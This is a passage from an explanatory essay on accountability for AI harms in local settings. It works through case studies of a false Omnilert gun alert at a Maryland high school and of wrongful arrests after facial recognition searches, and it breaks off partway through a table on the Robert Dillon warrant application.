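# Accountability for AI harms in schools, workplaces and local agencies compared with national incidents

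## What accountability needs and where it can fail

Accountability for AI harms means making the people who build, sell or use an AI system answer for the damage it does. Schools use these systems to scan for weapons, employers to sort job applications, and police departments to search for faces. An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system harms or nearly harms someone.

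An incident receives national scrutiny when a national regulator, a legislature or a court of inquiry investigates it, or when national news outlets cover it for some time. In a local setting, the first and often only investigator is the organisation that used the system, or a city, county or state body. An incident can begin in a local setting and draw national attention later. The distinction is based on who investigates and how widely people notice, not how severe the harm is. Harm in a local setting can be serious, as when armed police handcuffed a pupil at a Maryland high school after a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun.

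### Facts, questions and consequences

Researchers who write about algorithms often start from a definition of accountability from public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an audit office, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman may expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act.

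Bovens treats transparency as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. A school district that posts its software contracts online is transparent, and it becomes accountable when a school board can demand an explanation of a contract and cancel it.

People often dispute the facts of an AI harm before anyone tries to explain them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* includes a formulation by Olsen that begins with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Together, these sources give a working definition with three parts: someone establishes what happened, someone with authority asks the responsible party to explain, and a consequence or remedy can follow. The responsible party can face a consequence without the harmed person getting a remedy. For example, a company may lose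 a contract over a faulty system while a worker who was dismissed because of that system receives nothing.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) ask who is accountable for any AI system, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They also revisit four obstacles that Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, described in 1996. Many people contribute to a system, so it is hard to say who is at fault when it fails. Developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs". People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability in their terms of service.

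*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of 962 incidents in a public database, gives an example of the first obstacle. A hospital used an algorithm to predict sepsis that had a much higher error rate than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. If the hospital had relied on the advertised figures, a patient could ask both the hospital and the developer what went wrong and might not get a full answer from either.

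### Who holds the evidence

The vendor is the company that makes or sells the AI system, and the deployer is the school, employer or agency that uses it. For example, if a firm licenses a CV-screening program to a supermarket chain that lets the program reject applicants, the firm is the vendor and the chain is the deployer.

A harmed person usually deals with the deployer, which may know little about the product. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a form with 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments put to AI vendors. They interviewed 19 vendors and officials and read 39 completed forms. The answers often lacked the detail on design, testing and oversight that an agency would need to judge a system, and vendors tended to treat the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The paper also cites earlier research in which open-records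 requests to 42 US agencies showed that governments did not know basic facts, such as what data their systems were trained on.

Video can settle part of what happened. Police body cameras record video and sound, and the department holds the file. A driver who disputes an officer's account of a traffic stop has to ask the department for the recording and may wait months for it. Bystander video comes from someone other than the people or body whose conduct is in question, such as a shopper who films the same stop from the pavement and can publish the clip at once. Neither recording shows what the software did. A camera can capture officers drawing their guns but miss the alert that sent them and the threshold that triggered it.

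For that, investigators need another kind of record. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records *from* a system, which document what it did (such as logs of its inputs and outputs), from records *about* it, which document what its owners intended (such as risk assessments and staff training manuals). They surveyed 100 practitioners who work with algorithmic systems, and 87% said their organisations automatically record information about these systems. However, 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to data to fit their performance targets and reversed them after the audit. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and worked in many sectors, so the survey cannot show how often this happens in schools or police forces.

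Gaps like these create evidentiary deniability, meaning that a responsible party can dispute a harm or its cause because records are missing, withheld, ambiguous or alleged to be fake. For example, a warehouse manager can deny that a monitoring camera ever flagged a dismissed worker if the software deletes its alerts after thirty days. Whether the manager is lying or doesn't know, the worker can't use the deleted alert to prove otherwise.

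Audit access is an outsider's legal and practical ability to examine a system's design, logs, error rates and use. A parent whose child is accused of cheating can paste essays into an AI-writing detector to see how it reacts, but needs the vendor's or the school's cooperation to learn how many honest pupils it has flagged. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI companies, sorts audit access into levels. Black-box access, which the parent already has, allows an auditor to query a system and study its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings. Outside-the-box access, part of which the parent needs, covers training data, source code, documentation and logs.

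A contract may grant audit access that auditors do not get in practice. According to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), vendors to public institutions invoke trade secrets, and technical complexity and restricted access often make oversight unworkable even where audit rights exist on paper. Deployers do not always mind, since systems nobody can scrutinise are particularly useful for avoiding responsibility, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes. But this degree of secrecy is avoidable. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, notes that auditors of medical devices and ordinary IT systems get full access, although those industries also have intellectual property to protect.

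### The reporting funnel

Even a well-documented harm may never become public knowledge. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The right-hand column below follows an invented case in which a screening program wrongly rejects a job applicant.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the applicant's case could drop out |
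|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can detect it | The applicant gets a standard rejection and suspects nothing |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure | The applicant blames a recruiter |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The employer deletes the score |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The applicant settles and signs a confidentiality agreement |
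| Capture | The database picks up the report | A small newspaper runs the story and nobody submits it |
| Within scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | An editor finds a general complaint about hiring software and no specific event |

Recording a harm in a database is different from holding someone accountable for it. A headteacher may clear a wrongly accused pupil and apologise without any outsider hearing of it, and a database may list a harm that nobody answered for. The early stages matter for both, because an applicant who never learns that software made the decision has no reason to complain.

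Mengesha and colleagues expect a harm to be most likely to pass through every stage when it is sudden, dramatic, novel and clearly caused by AI, and when it occurs in a regulated sector to a vocal, English-speaking and well-resourced victim. One of their examples is a fatal autonomous vehicle collision that a regulator investigates. They give algorithmic bias cases that people take to court a moderate chance. Slow, diffuse harms to marginalised or remote populations tend to drop out, especially in unregulated fields where nobody keeps a record. They imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. These are reasoned expectations, and the paper does not estimate what share of harms passes each stage.

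They do argue that the biases multiply from stage to stage, and some illustrative arithmetic shows how much that matters. Let *p*₁ be the share of harms that pass the first stage, *p*₂ the share of the remainder that pass the second, and so on. The share that reaches the public record is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

If every stage passes 95% of the harms that reach it, *P* is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If every stage passes 70%, *P* is 0.70⁶, or about 12%. If two settings with these rates had 1,000 harms each, the database would show about 735 incidents for the first and 118 for the second, and a reader would think the first was about six times as dangerous. A single bad stage can have a similar effect. If five stages pass 95% and one passes 10%, about 8% of harms reach the database.

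### Scale and its rivals

Harms in local settings may escape the scrutiny that national incidents receive. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, holds that federal bodies tend to have centralised oversight, while local governments have limited capacity and often rely on informal and inconsistent methods. Dedyaev takes this claim from earlier scholarship as part of a theoretical framework, and the paper's thirty cases mainly compare what each level of government uses AI for. In *Fault Lines* (2026), practitioners who work with special educational needs describe schools and local authorities as "resource-starved", with staff who learn about AI in an ad hoc way. Both sources make weak local scrutiny plausible, but neither traces a set of harms to see who was held accountable.

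Other explanations could account for the same pattern. Perhaps a regulator with legal powers matters more than scale. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that companies file with the US securities regulator, and found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Where companies did change course, the paper credits pressure from regulators, courts or the press. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. That settlement concerned only Illinois, which suggests that a legal claim need not be national to change what a very large company does.

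Accountability may also depend on whether a harm has an identifiable victim. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings missed 98% of incidents that harm society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem. The filings missed 55% to 64% of incidents involving discrimination or privacy, where a particular person can often complain or sue. The researchers suspect that companies disclose harms when somebody can make them costly, though they saw only the disclosures and had no data on costs. But being identifiable is of limited use to a victim who cannot act on it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the harmed child is often not the person who accepted the terms of service or who can seek redress.

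Knowing who was responsible seems to help less than expected. In the database that Richards and colleagues studied, neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of incidents, yet these made up 29% of the incidents with a tagged response. Only 48 incidents had a tagged response, and many of the responses came from victims, campaigners and legislators, so they reflect public outcry more than answers from the people at fault.

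Severity may also help explain which harms draw a response, but it cannot be enough on its own. Mengesha and colleagues expect dramatic harms to surface more readily. Yet Richards and colleagues found only one response in their category of incidents in which governments harmed members of the public, even though some of those incidents were wrongful arrests.

Accountability can also depend on whether evidence survives. In 2023, pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. Some students and staff were said to have seen the images in private group chats, but the police recovered none, which hampered their investigation. Even so, as Richards and colleagues recount, parents organised, one of the girls and her mother lobbied in Washington, and New Jersey committed to drafting new laws. The missing evidence hindered legislators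 much less than the police because legislators did not have to identify a culprit, so the evidence that accountability requires depends on the forum.

These explanations overlap with scale, since a national regulator works at national scale and also has legal powers. Telling them apart requires cases such as a local harm covered by a strong state law, or a national scandal in which the records have vanished. If those responsible answer for the local harm but not for the national scandal, scale is a poor explanation.

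### The selection problem

Researchers can study only the cases that have surfaced. For example, Mengesha and colleagues treat the documented wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches as a lower bound, because the count includes only those that reached a court or the press. They decline to say whether the risk is rising or falling, because state and local police conduct most of these searches and nobody systematically counts them.

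Autonomous vehicles in the United States are a useful contrast because a federal regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so the rate fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The mileage is extrapolated from industry figures, but it is enough to show that the number of reports can nearly double while the rate per mile falls. No comparable denominator exists for the facial recognition searches.

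Selection also makes the features that help a harm become public look more common than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that video exists for 100 of 1,000 local harms, and that half of the harms with video become public but only 5% of the others do. The public then learns of 50 cases with video and 45 without. More than half of the known cases have video, compared with a tenth of all the harms, so anyone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that local harms are usually caught on video. For the same reason, known cases overstate how often the person harmed has a determined parent or a good lawyer.

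The share of incidents that gets reported can also change over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI increases the number of incidents people report, while individual failures may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that systems are safer or that the press is covering fewer failures.

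Case studies can show where an inquiry stalled, which record got it moving again and who had the power to demand that record. One local harm that ends in a full explanation and a remedy is enough to refute the idea that local harms always escape scrutiny. To find out how often they escape it, researchers would need figures from deployers, such as the total number of alerts a school's weapons detector raised in a year and how many were false.

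## A false gun alert at a Maryland high school

Baltimore County Public Schools began using a weapons detector of this kind in 2023 and had it running in all 165 of its schools by spring 2024. The detector, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, searches video from a school's existing security cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025 it raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School while they waited for a ride home from football practice. District and police staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but police officers arrived with their guns drawn seventeen minutes later.

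The appeal of such systems is speed. Omnilert (2023) promised a "near-instant response at the first sight of a gun" when it announced the contract, which it described as the largest deployment of visual gun detection in the United States. A rival company, Evolv, sells scanners that check people as they walk through an entrance. According to Parker and Pryce of The Baltimore Sun, the county's deal with Omnilert was worth $2.6 million, and Baltimore City's deal with Evolv was worth $5.5 million.

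### From the camera to the police

Several people should look at an image before the police hear about it. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the first steps. The software looks for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image. They can then forward it to the school's security staff, along with video and an enlarged picture of the suspected weapon.

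According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety then either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it. If they cancel it, nobody takes further action. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

The district describes alerts as going straight from the software to its safety staff, but Matthews and the students' lawyers both report that Omnilert employees reviewed the picture of Allen and passed it on. If the lawyers are right, Omnilert supplied human judgement as well as software, and a court can ask whether its employees were careless.

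### Nineteen minutes

Eight days after the incident, the district published a timeline. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a facilitator from the county police department reviewed and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first officer reached the school at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

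The principal did not know the alert had been cancelled. The Baltimore Banner, a local news organisation, explains why in its account of a later report by state inspectors. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal received it by text message, opened the linked video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspectors noted that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could overlook the text message about the cancellation. The principal told the inspectors about watching the video and trying to contact safety staff, and about noticing the cancellation only after police personnel said officers had cleared the school grounds.

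So the warning reached the police by a route outside the software. The alert stayed cancelled in Omnilert's system, where the district's timeline shows no further action after 7:06. An auditor who examined only the system's logs might find a false alarm that staff had caught in two minutes and no record of the armed response. The police department's facilitator had helped to cancel the alert and knew there was no threat, but the officers on their way to the school did not know this.

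An early story by the television station WJZ, republished by The Baltimore Banner, gives a different order of events, with the cancellation coming after officers had confirmed that there was no weapon. That is probably a mistake, because even the students, who have good reason to challenge the district's version, accept that officials cancelled the alert within two minutes.

### What the body cameras recorded

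The district's timeline ends with the first officer's arrival and mentions neither guns nor handcuffs. Allen himself disclosed both in an account that Griffin (2025) published in The Baltimore Banner two days after the incident. Allen said officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car, searched him and found only the Doritos bag.

Baltimore County Police released the body-camera footage the following weekend, and it confirmed the main points. The Banner reported that the video shows officers surrounding the group with their guns drawn. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert that falsely identified* describes officers ordering several people to the ground, handcuffing Allen and searching him. They then removed the handcuffs, explained what had happened and thanked him for cooperating. One officer told the students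 that the cameras "pick up on things that look like guns". An officer also said that "AI is not the best".

The footage also shows the officers looking at the picture from the alert, and several of them concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. They had the benefit of hindsight, having already searched Allen and found no gun, but the three people who cancelled the alert had dismissed the threat without searching anyone. A second careful look at the picture before anyone sent armed officers might well have prevented the confrontation.

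Accounts still differ on how many students the officers searched. WJZ reported that officers detained the whole group and searched one person. The students say that officers handcuffed and searched all four. In their version, described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys. As the officers left, one allegedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". The number searched also matters legally, because the alert concerned an object in Allen's hand and the police would need some other reason to search three boys who had been standing or sitting near him.

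The cameras started recording the encounter long after Omnilert's staff had looked at the picture and the principal had missed the alert's cancellation. An investigator who could question the district was needed to reconstruct those earlier steps.

### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education examines schools and the companies that do business with them. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the office can subpoena witnesses, take testimony under oath and compel people to hand over information, but it cannot make arrests. In the year to 30 November 2025, the office, which has an authorised staff of 16, received 583 complaints, 62 of them about Baltimore County. It escalated 15 complaints to an investigation and two to an investigative audit.

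Most complaints to the office therefore do not lead to a full investigation, but the complaints about Kenwood did. Several people had complained that the district was "operating an ineffective and inefficient artificial intelligence", and some claimed that the software targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. The words "ineffective and inefficient" suit an office that mainly pursues fraud, waste and abuse in education. The office has authority over schools and their contractors, so the officers' decision to draw their guns was a matter for other bodies.

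The inspectors reported to the superintendent in November 2025 that Omnilert "did not show any bias" when it flagged Allen, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender and focuses on moving objects. This is weak evidence, because a detector that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if it struggles to tell a dark object from a dark hand in poor light. To check for bias, investigators would have to compare how often the system raises false alerts about Black and white students who spend similar amounts of time on camera. The Banner's account of the report includes no such comparison.

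Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. Testing the software could not answer that question, because it concerns a decision a person made after the software issued its alert.

The inspectors also disputed the popular account that the software mistook a bag of chips for a gun. They attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. Matthews adds that the object's reflective properties contributed. An Omnilert spokesperson had emphasized the bag, saying that the lighting on it and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. Engineers could try to separate these explanations by running the detector on copies of the image with the hand or the bag blacked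 out. The results could show other schools whether to expect false alerts from students holding objects such as phones at the same angle or from shiny packaging.

District staff told the inspectors that administrators, principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before Omnilert went live, but the inspectors could not verify this because nobody provided attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. Without the logs, the district cannot show that Kenwood's principal had learned that principals receive alerts only for information.

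The inspectors recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that executives and police train together on the procedure twice a year. They gave the district until 9 January 2026 to respond in writing. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

### Why "under 1%" is not an error rate

Omnilert had sent the district thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspectors found that fewer than 1% required notifying the police. The students' lawyers cite the investigation to claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false, but as Matthews points out, the finding does not show this. Some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about the pistol on a police officer's belt would also be correct without requiring a call to the police.

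The figure is no better as evidence that the system is safe, because it describes what reviewers decided to do about alerts, and reviewers can be wrong. The 99% of alerts that needed no police may also include the Kenwood alert, which ended with four teenagers at gunpoint. Staff cancelled that alert, so it would belong in the 99% if the inspectors counted it according to the district's procedure, which did not require a call to the police.

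The inspectors also found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Together, the two figures imply that of every 100,000 flagged objects, about 4,000 would reach the district and fewer than 40 would require a call to the police. Human review clearly removes many false alarms, but the figures do not show how many of the objects that required a call were guns, or how many guns the cameras missed.

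Suppose a district receives 4,000 alerts, passes 40 to the police and cancels the rest, none of which showed a real gun. If 36 of the 40 showed real guns and the cameras missed another four, the system detected 90% of the guns in view. If none of the 40 showed a real gun and the cameras missed four, it detected none. In both cases the district would report that 1% of alerts went to the police.

Different questions about the system's performance require different counts:

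| Question | Count that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How often is an alert wrong? | Alerts with no gun in the image, divided by all alerts |
| How often does the system miss a gun? | Guns in view of a camera that set off no alert, divided by all guns in view |
| How often do reviewers make mistakes? | Cancelled alerts that showed a gun, and validated alerts that did not |
| How often should a school expect a false alarm? | False alerts per school per year |
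| How often does a false alarm bring the police? | False alerts followed by a police response, including cancelled ones, divided by all false alerts |

Missed guns are the hardest to count, because a student may carry a gun past a camera without anyone finding out. Some are discovered only after a shooting. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert, shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system, alleging that the software was running but failed to detect the handgun. A vendor can reduce the number of missed guns by lowering the threshold for an alert, but this also causes more false alarms like the one at Kenwood.

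According to the Kenwood lawsuit, the software assigned a 90% probability that a firearm was present. If that estimate were reliable, nine out of ten alerts with the same score would show a gun. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police, so either most alerts scored far lower or the scores are unreliable. A list of past alerts with their scores and outcomes would show which explanation is right.

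The number of cameras is also uncertain. The district wrote of "over 7,000" in October 2025, about the same number as in Omnilert's announcement two years earlier, but inspectors counted 9,500 a month later. Both figures could be true, but using 7,000 instead of 9,500 would make the rate of false alerts per camera 36% higher.

More than two years before the incident, Murphy (2023), in *Omnilert Information Request*, used Maryland's public records law to ask the district for the software's code, any audits and studies of its accuracy, the contracts, the training materials and the rules for its use. Murphy filed the request on 24 August 2023 through MuckRock, a website that publishes such requests and the replies. The district sent letters after each of two reminders, and the exchange ends with a file labelled "Responsive Records". The district therefore released something, but its covering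 messages do not indicate whether it had an accuracy study to release. Such a study could have given parents an error rate before the system had reached every school.

### The defence and the lawsuit

Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program had worked as intended, because it raised an alert for people to check. Omnilert also says its system operated as designed. Both are right about the first two minutes, when the software flagged an object and trained staff rejected the alert. But the design was also dangerous, because it sent text messages to a principal who was not supposed to act on them, and the inspectors found that a cancellation was easy to miss on a phone.

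The police department separately defended its officers, saying they "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time", which was that someone at a school had a weapon. Together, these defences leave little for anyone to answer for, except perhaps the principal and the resource officer who passed on the alert. As Nissenbaum warned, each participant can point to a part of the process that worked and to someone else who acted next.

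Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, similarly said that when something goes very wrong, "you have multiple failure points", The Baltimore Banner reported. Jones had called for a review of the technology. A week after the incident, he commended the district and the police for examining it with him and said they had shared examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes. The joint statement gives no details of those examples. The district later reported that it had retrained all its administrators and its police partners in November, and it offered the students counselling.

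Some independent evidence supports the technology. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, an article in the security trade publication SecurityInfoWatch, reports that Nashville's schools installed a similar system across the district after the Antioch shooting, and that the system had detected at least six guns by March 2026. Investigators there attributed the earlier failure to the camera's position. Detecting six guns in a school district is a serious benefit, but weighing it against the harm of false alarms would also require knowing how many false alarms there were.

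Retraining may protect other students, but it does not compensate the four at Kenwood. Allen told WMAR-2 News that he no longer felt safe waiting outside after practice, and his grandfather later said Allen was in therapy. On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. According to *Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, they allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully and that school officials lacked adequate safeguards to keep a false alert from bringing armed officers, and they accuse Omnilert of negligence. They also allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

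The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, treats the case as a test of whether a vendor is liable for a false alarm. The answer is unclear because people made several decisions between Omnilert's alert and the handcuffing. Omnilert can argue that the cancellation broke the causal link between its mistake and the harm. The students can reply that a company that sells alerts to schools should expect someone to act on a false one, especially if its messages make the cancellation easy to miss.

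The lawyers go further than the inspectors. They also want cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and responding officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, the inspectors' app might have helped the principal see the cancellation. But once the principal had called the resource officer, only a check by that officer, the precinct or the responding officers could have stopped the response.

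### Other false alarms

On 7 November 2025, eighteen days after the Kenwood incident, Omnilert raised another false alarm in the same district when it flagged a possible weapon at Parkville High School. A police supervisor asked for a search of the property "out of an abundance of caution", and staff moved students to a supervised area while officers searched. The officers found no weapon. The district had already promised further training, but police caution can still empty classrooms when an alert is wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harm reports, lists Parkville as a separate incident based on a single news report.

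In December 2025, a weapons detection system at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun and set off a lockdown. The OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025), an entry in an international incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that describes disruption and worried students and staff. The summary mentions no investigation, and no drawn guns or handcuffs, the details that made the Kenwood incident widely known.

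The false alarm at Kenwood did prompt some scrutiny of a rival product in another district. Parker and Pryce report that Mark Conway, a Baltimore City councilman, proposed a resolution on oversight of the city's own AI security systems, citing the incident and reported problems with Evolv. The city had a contract with Evolv and had not bought Omnilert.

Human mistakes also undermine much simpler equipment. According to Education Week (2026), a student in Dallas walked through metal detectors at school in April 2024 and shot a classmate in the thigh later that day. School police blamed "human error". A year later, a student at the same school let a classmate in through a locked side door, who then shot and wounded four people.

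## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches

Police at Kenwood removed Taki Allen's handcuffs after they searched him and found no gun. Someone arrested after a false facial recognition match cannot be cleared as quickly, because they may have to show where they were on a particular day months earlier. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited.

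### From a photograph to a name

Police use facial recognition to identify unknown people. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, describes the steps. An operator begins with a probe photo, often a frame from a security camera. The software finds the face, may resize or enhance the image, and converts the facial features into a digital code called a template. It compares this template with those of the photos in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists candidates, sometimes dozens or even hundreds, and a person decides whether any is worth pursuing.

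Florida's facial recognition system, FACES, belongs to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. In 2022 the system held more than 38.5 million images, and at least 196 law enforcement agencies could search it. The images include driver's licence photos as well as mugshots, so a Floridian with no criminal record can appear as a possible match.

Licence photos and mugshots usually show a well-lit face looking straight at the camera. Probe photos are often dark, blurred or taken at an angle, which makes the comparison less reliable. Checking the candidates is also hard because the software has already discarded the faces that look obviously different. Dillon's lawyers cite research in which even professional facial examiners made errors about 30% of the time on simulated tasks of this kind.

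If the culprit's photo is not in the database, every candidate is innocent. The list may look much the same either way.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance of guilt

A similarity score measures how close two templates are. Some systems express it as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000, so the same result might appear as 93% or as 930. Neither figure is the probability that the photos show the same person.

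That probability depends heavily on how many people the software has searched. Suppose, for illustration, that a database holds photos of 10 million people and that the software wrongly reports a match in one of every 100,000 comparisons. A single search would then produce about

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 innocent candidates.

If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds them, there are 101 candidates and one is guilty. Picking a candidate at random would identify the culprit about 1% of the time, even if every candidate had a score of 93% or more. Yet the vendor could truthfully say that its software rejects 99.999% of innocent people. In practice, a high-ranked candidate is more likely to be the culprit than a low-ranked one, and error rates vary with the software, its settings and the quality of the photo. But an officer who receives one name and one score can't tell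 how many other people scored nearly as well.

Other evidence can quickly reduce the number of candidates. Suppose the police know that the culprit lives near enough to the crime scene to go there regularly, as does one in 100 people in the database. About one innocent candidate would remain alongside the culprit, and each one's chance of being guilty would rise from 1% to about 50%.

A photo lineup helps much less. Police show a witness the suspect's photo among "fillers", photos of people who resemble the suspect but whom police know to be innocent. The software picked the suspect for looking like the culprit, so an innocent suspect will often look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit from a lineup 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. If the police held a separate lineup for each of the 101 candidates, the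 witness would pick the culprit 0.8 times on average and an innocent person 60 times. Even if the witness was honest and completely certain, the chance that a person they picked is guilty would be 0.8 ÷ 60.8, or about 1.3%, compared with 1 in 101, or about 1%, before the lineup.

### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

A woman used a fake ID in a series of frauds at banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the photo from the ID through their own facial recognition software. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), which draws on Lipps's lawsuit, the software returned a social media photo of Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, as a possible lead. Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025 outside her home, where she was looking after a neighbour's children.

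Lipps spent several months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. Part of the delay concerned alleged probation violations in an older, unrelated case, so the Fargo warrant may not account for all of that time. A North Dakota court set bond at $100,000, which she could not pay. She and her lawyer then produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee when the frauds occurred. Prosecutors dropped the charges and she left jail on Christmas Eve, having lost her home and car. A detective could have looked for similar evidence before requesting a warrant.

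The case became public in March 2026, about eight months after the arrest. Lipps gave an interview to WDAY, a Fargo television station, and her lawyers investigated the case themselves. Fargo police initially said they had used the right safeguards. A week later, Police Chief Dave Zibolski told a press conference that this was wrong, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*. He had just discovered that the lead came from West Fargo's software, not the state database his department was supposed to use.

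Zibolski had also found a more basic mistake. Fargo's detectives had assumed that West Fargo had searched for the woman in the surveillance footage as well as the face on her ID. A match with the ID suggests only whose picture was on the card, not who had been in the bank. The software may even have matched the photo correctly. If the fraudster had put a stranger's photo on the card, a perfect system would have led the police to that stranger. Comparing Lipps with the footage could have revealed the problem, and her lawsuit says that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from the suspect's.

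The chief temporarily banned his officers from using other departments' facial recognition and promised them training. He apologised for any damage to the community's trust but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

West Fargo police, who ran the search, replied that they had shared the lead at Fargo's request. They had not asked prosecutors to charge Lipps over the incident in their own city because their detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. Fargo police obtained an arrest warrant after receiving the lead.

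In September 2026 Lipps sued the city of Fargo and Lucas Heck, the detective who requested the warrant, for $10 million. She claims that Heck failed to investigate properly and that his department failed to train and supervise its officers. She does not accuse Heck of using the software himself, and the company that made it is not a defendant.

### What the judge did not hear about Robert Dillon

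The record of what the police knew before the arrest is fuller in Dillon's case. In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the restaurant's surveillance footage on a screen with his phone. The investigator, Scott O'Connell, circulated images of the suspect to nearby agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a facial recognition program. O'Connell recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

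O'Connell called Dillon the same day. In January 2024 a colleague showed the restaurant's manager a photo lineup, and she wrote that she was 100% sure about Dillon's picture. The file has no entries for the next six months, until O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant on 31 July. A judge signed it the next day.

According to Dillon's lawyers, the application left out or misdescribed much of what O'Connell knew:

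| What the investigator knew | What the application told the judge |
|---|---|
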